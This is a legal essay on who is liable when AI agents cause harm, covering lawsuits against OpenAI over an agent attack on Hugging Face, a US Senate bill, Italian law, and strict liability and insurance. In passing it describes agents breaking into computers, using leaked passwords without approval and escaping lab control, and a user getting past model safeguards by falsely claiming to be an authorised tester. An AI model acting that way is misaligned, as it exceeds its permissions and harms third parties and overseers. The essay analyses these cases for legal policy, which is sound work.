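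LASST also had to explain why it was the one suing. The hacking statute gives a civil claim to the owner of the computer or data, and Hugging Face has not sued. LASST therefore used California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show an injury of its own. It says its staff put aside dozens of hours of other work to brief regulators and the public. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of injury in a doctors' association's suit. But AB 316 refers to harm that the AI caused "to the plaintiff", and LASST's lost staff time is only distantly connected to a break-in at another company. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

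According to Bot Mutiny, LASST wants a court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers, directly or through agents. It isn't asking for damages. If OpenAI is right that it didn't know about the July attack, an order against knowing access would not have prevented it.

### California's own suit

Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit of 16 November has a better chance of avoiding these problems, because a public official doesn't have to show that he was injured himself. The suit makes two claims, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The first is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights, by testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to contain them. The second is that OpenAI misled users and the public about its testing.

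Neither claim depends on who entered Hugging Face's computers. The claim about misleading the public concerns statements people made, and the nuisance claim concerns a danger the company created. Knowledge still matters to the nuisance claim, but it is knowledge of the danger rather than of who would be harmed. When a California appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for a public nuisance in 2017, it relied on evidence that they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous, and didn't ask whether they knew which children would fall ill. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents in testing more than 80 times, which would be strong evidence that it knew of the danger, at least for tests that came after most of those incidents.

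OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That could help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry, but a company can follow industry practice and still be careless.

Bonta wants a court order changing how OpenAI works, the profits from the practices he objects to, and $2,500 for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, a trivial sum for such a company. The total would be far larger if the court counted a violation for every user OpenAI misled. The order is probably the more valuable remedy because it could require particular safeguards before the next test, whereas a criminal court mostly judges past conduct.

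### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Some senators think that some of these cases deserve criminal condemnation, which a civil judgment doesn't provide. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, compared AI agents to other products. He argued that if an agent crashes a hospital's emergency room because of reckless design, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the next day.

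The US Senate bill on AI agents would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which now requires intentional access, and would create separate rules for operators and developers. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives the most detailed account. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking.

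This operator rule is hard to apply as 葉 reports it, because recklessness is a person's state of mind and the law does not recognise an agent as having one. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the rule more simply as liability for "reckless deployment" by users. The difference matters because the bill would greatly extend the present law if the operator need only be reckless about hacking, but would add little if he must know that the agent will hack somebody. The table applies both readings to the manager, assuming that "operator" includes an employee who gives an agent its task.

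| What the manager was thinking | CFAA today | Bill, if recklessness is enough | Bill, if knowledge is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version B: "Break in if you have to" | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty only if he was almost sure it would |
| Version B: "It may break in, and that's fine" | Probably not guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Version B: "It could break in, but it will refuse" | Not guilty | Guilty if the risk was still substantial | Not guilty |
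| Version B: nothing about a break-in | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Version C: first request | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Version C: same request after he learns of the break-in | Not guilty unless he intended another | Probably guilty | Depends how sure he was |

The recklessness reading would have roughly the same effect in American law as conditional intent has in German law, but it would also cover some managers who seriously trusted the agent to refuse. Either reading requires damage or loss. Under the CFAA's present definitions, copying a list isn't damage, but the rival's cost of investigating the break-in is a loss.

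The developer rule is stricter, and in version C the company that built the agent would be prosecuted instead of the manager. A prosecutor would hardly need to argue that the developer knew its agent could hack, since nearly every capable coding agent can, so the trial would be about whether the developer took reasonable precautions. If the agent used a leaked password without asking anyone, the developer would have to explain why nothing stopped it.

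"Should have known" is a negligence standard, which American criminal law uses sparingly, though the Clean Water Act includes it. In 1994 a worker on an Alaskan railway project hit an oil pipeline with a digger, and oil ran into a river. The supervisor, Edward Hanousek, was off duty at home. A jury convicted him of negligently discharging oil because he had left the pipeline unprotected, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 1999. An engineer who released an agent without a working approval check would be in a similar position. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, so the bill would need to specify whose negligence counts. Otherwise a prosecutor might charge the employee whose name was on the release instead of the executive who refused to pay for more testing.

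Developers of open-weight models would be hardest to judge. They may release a model that refuses to hack, and a stranger may then remove the refusals in an afternoon. If courts held that a precaution is reasonable only if it survives such tampering, the bill would in effect ban powerful open-weight models, which goes further than its sponsors have announced.

The bill would also let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general bring cases. State cases could help when federal prosecutors are busy or unwilling to act, though a developer might then face up to fifty different interpretations of what counts as a reasonable precaution.

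The bill is not law, and sources differ on whether it has been introduced. In Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, the senators "announced" it. LaCasse wrote a day later, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, that they planned to introduce it, while Graham (2026) wrote, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, that they already had. Any bill the present Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced. Even if this one passed, it could not make the Hugging Face attack a crime, because the US Constitution bars retroactive criminal laws.

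Another proposal would leave criminal law unchanged. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes the CLAIM Act, with which Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts congresswoman, wants to help third parties bring claims against the companies that develop AI. The rival is a third party because it has no contract with the company that made the manager's agent.

### Longer sentences in Italy

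Italy changed its criminal law first. Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October that year, lets a judge increase the sentence for an offence, normally by up to a third, if the offender used AI as an insidious means of committing it. The same increase can apply if the use of AI made it harder for the public or the victim to defend against the offence, or made its consequences worse. The law also sets higher penalties for certain crimes committed with AI, such as market manipulation, and creates an offence of spreading harmful deepfakes.

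The higher sentence applies only after a conviction, so it doesn't help in versions B and C. It could matter in version A, where an Italian judge could increase the sentence because the fifty agents made the consequences worse. Under the US Sentencing Guidelines, the agents don't count as participants. The three conditions should protect an offender who used AI only to tidy up an email. They are less helpful to an unskilled offender who used an agent to do what an expert would have done by hand, because he may get a longer sentence than the expert for the same harm.

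Another part of the law instructs the government to draft offences for people who intentionally or negligently fail to adopt security measures when they produce, distribute or professionally use AI systems. The failure must create a concrete danger to life, public safety or national security. Such an offence could cover a laboratory that resumed a dangerous test, even if no one was hurt. It could not cover the sales manager or his employer, because the theft of a customer list creates no such danger.

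### Krook's two proposals

Krook would impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for commonly known risks. If this rule applied to users, the manager in version B who never thought about a break-in would be liable, provided enough people know that agents break in. He would also be liable in version C, although he named lawful sources.

English law has a similar rule for dogs. A keeper who knew that his dog was dangerous in the relevant way is liable for some injuries it causes, however careful he was. Krook's test would instead depend on common knowledge, so it might punish a user who did not know of the risk, such as an elderly person who has heard of agents only as something that books train tickets. Someone must also decide when a risk became common knowledge, and programmers knew about misbehaving agents long before sales managers did. A published list of risks, with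 a date for each, would be fairer than leaving a jury to decide after the event.

Krook also proposes an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards. The amateur who falsely told Claude and Codex that he was an authorised tester would have committed it the first time he did so. The prosecutor wouldn't have to prove what the agents did next or that he foresaw it. The offence would also cover someone who modifies an open-weight model so that it stops refusing requests, although the police might never find out.

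An offence of bypassing AI safeguards would most obviously threaten honest researchers. People who test models for weaknesses routinely bypass safeguards, and OpenAI switched off its own to run ExploitGym. American copyright law has had the same problem since 1998, when Congress banned people from breaking the digital locks on films and software. Security researchers complained that the ban covered their work and had to obtain exemptions. Congress made breaking these locks a crime only when done wilfully and for profit, and a similar limit would spare most researchers here. The offence would also need to define a safeguard. A manager who chooses "Skip all approvals" from a menu turns off a protection using an option the provider gave him, and it would be harsh to treat that as bypassing a safeguard.

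### Evidence from the agent's behaviour

*Operational Agency* would leave offences as they are but change how claimants and prosecutors prove their cases. It would treat the goals an agent pursues as evidence of what the people behind it intended, the agent's predictions as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care they took.

Evidence about safeguards is the most convincing, because somebody chose them. If an agent has no check before it types in a password, either the developer left it out or a user turned it off. An agent's goals are less reliable evidence, because an agent that scans a rival's server may be doing what its user wanted or may have misunderstood a request for public information.

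Predictions are the riskiest to rely on. Suppose the log in version B shows that the agent considered the rival's server, noted that entering it would be illegal and went ahead. A jury would find that striking, but the log shows only that the agent foresaw the crime. The manager may not have read it at the time, and treating the agent's prediction as his would then convict him based on knowledge he didn't have. It is fairer to infer knowledge when the defendant is a laboratory that has thousands of such logs from earlier tests and staff whose job is to read them. The proposal therefore closes part of the evidence gap for companies, but could punish individual users unfairly if courts applied it to everyone in the same way.

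### The case for strict liability

All these rules except Krook's first proposal still require the claimant or prosecutor to prove that someone was at fault. LaCasse reports that at the September hearing, Paul Ohm recommended making AI developers and deployers strictly liable when an agent's cyberattack causes death or serious physical injury. He also wants Congress to let people sue under the CFAA when an agent carries out the attack. The CFAA already allows some victims to sue, but they must show that the defendant violated the statute, so they too must prove intent.

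The law has long imposed strict liability for unusual dangers. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the harm it does, however good the cage was. The neighbours had no say in the keeper's decision to have a tiger, so it seems fair that he should bear the cost. A patient whose hospital loses power because an AI agent escaped from a laboratory is in much the same position as the neighbours.

Strict liability also saves the patient from having to prove what a careful laboratory would have done, which an outsider can rarely know. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, pointed out that it also gives a company reason to consider whether to carry on an activity at all, because the company must pay for any harm it causes even when it takes reasonable care. Under negligence, it would pay nothing for that harm. A laboratory facing strict liability might therefore decide that the last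 hundred thousand test runs are not worth the risk.

### Fault

Strict liability makes people pay even when they have done nothing wrong. This is more tolerable in civil law than in criminal law, because somebody has to bear the loss and damages carry less stigma than a conviction. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1970), a teacher who let rooms in a farmhouse was convicted of managing premises used for smoking cannabis, although she did not know that her tenants smoked it there. The House of Lords quashed her conviction and held that courts should presume that a serious offence requires a guilty mind unless Parliament clearly provides otherwise. The manager in version C resembles the teacher, since he allowed something to act out of his sight and had no reason to suspect it.

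Ohm mostly keeps to this distinction, because he proposes strict liability as a basis for compensation. He told the senators that criminal law also has a place, but that hacking laws may not cover some cases because they require proof of intent.

### Useful work

The second objection is that people would stop using agents for worthwhile jobs, or would watch every step and lose most of the benefit. Several Republicans at the hearing worried that regulation would help China overtake the United States. In principle, strict liability discourages only activities that cause more harm than they are worth. If an agent saves a company $1 million a year and causes $50,000 of damage, the company will pay for the damage and keep using the agent.

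The principle fails when the person who pays doesn't receive the benefit. A researcher who gives away a security tool earns nothing from the thousands of companies that use it, but might have to pay if a criminal misused it once. Strict liability would drive such people away even if their work did far more good than harm. Limiting strict liability to those who run or sell agents would avoid much of this problem.

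The European Union has adopted a limited version of this. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of private data. The rival could claim nothing under it, because it is a company that has lost control of business data.

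### Defendants who cannot pay

Liability also has little effect on someone who can't pay for the harm. Suppose a user with savings of $50,000 runs an agent that has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000, but the user can lose only his savings. His expected loss is therefore $500, and he has no financial reason to spend more than that on precautions. A stricter liability rule doesn't raise that amount. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. It is one of the better arguments for keeping criminal penalties, since a person without assets can still go to prison.

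Compulsory insurance would help. Drivers in Britain must insure their cars, and since 2021 the law has required the insurer to pay the victim first when a self-driving car causes an accident. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim doesn't have to find out whether the fault lay with the owner, the manufacturer or the software. Insurers would also charge more for badly behaved agents, giving a head of IT a financial reason to read the test results. But they would first need to estimate the risk, and some American insurers have instead sought to exclude AI from their business policies.

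A hacker running an open-weight model at home would not buy the insurance. Part of every British driver's premium goes to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. A levy on commercial AI providers could compensate some victims of anonymous agents in the same way. Honest users would bear the cost through higher prices, and the fund would have to decide whether to pay companies like the rival or only people who had been hurt.
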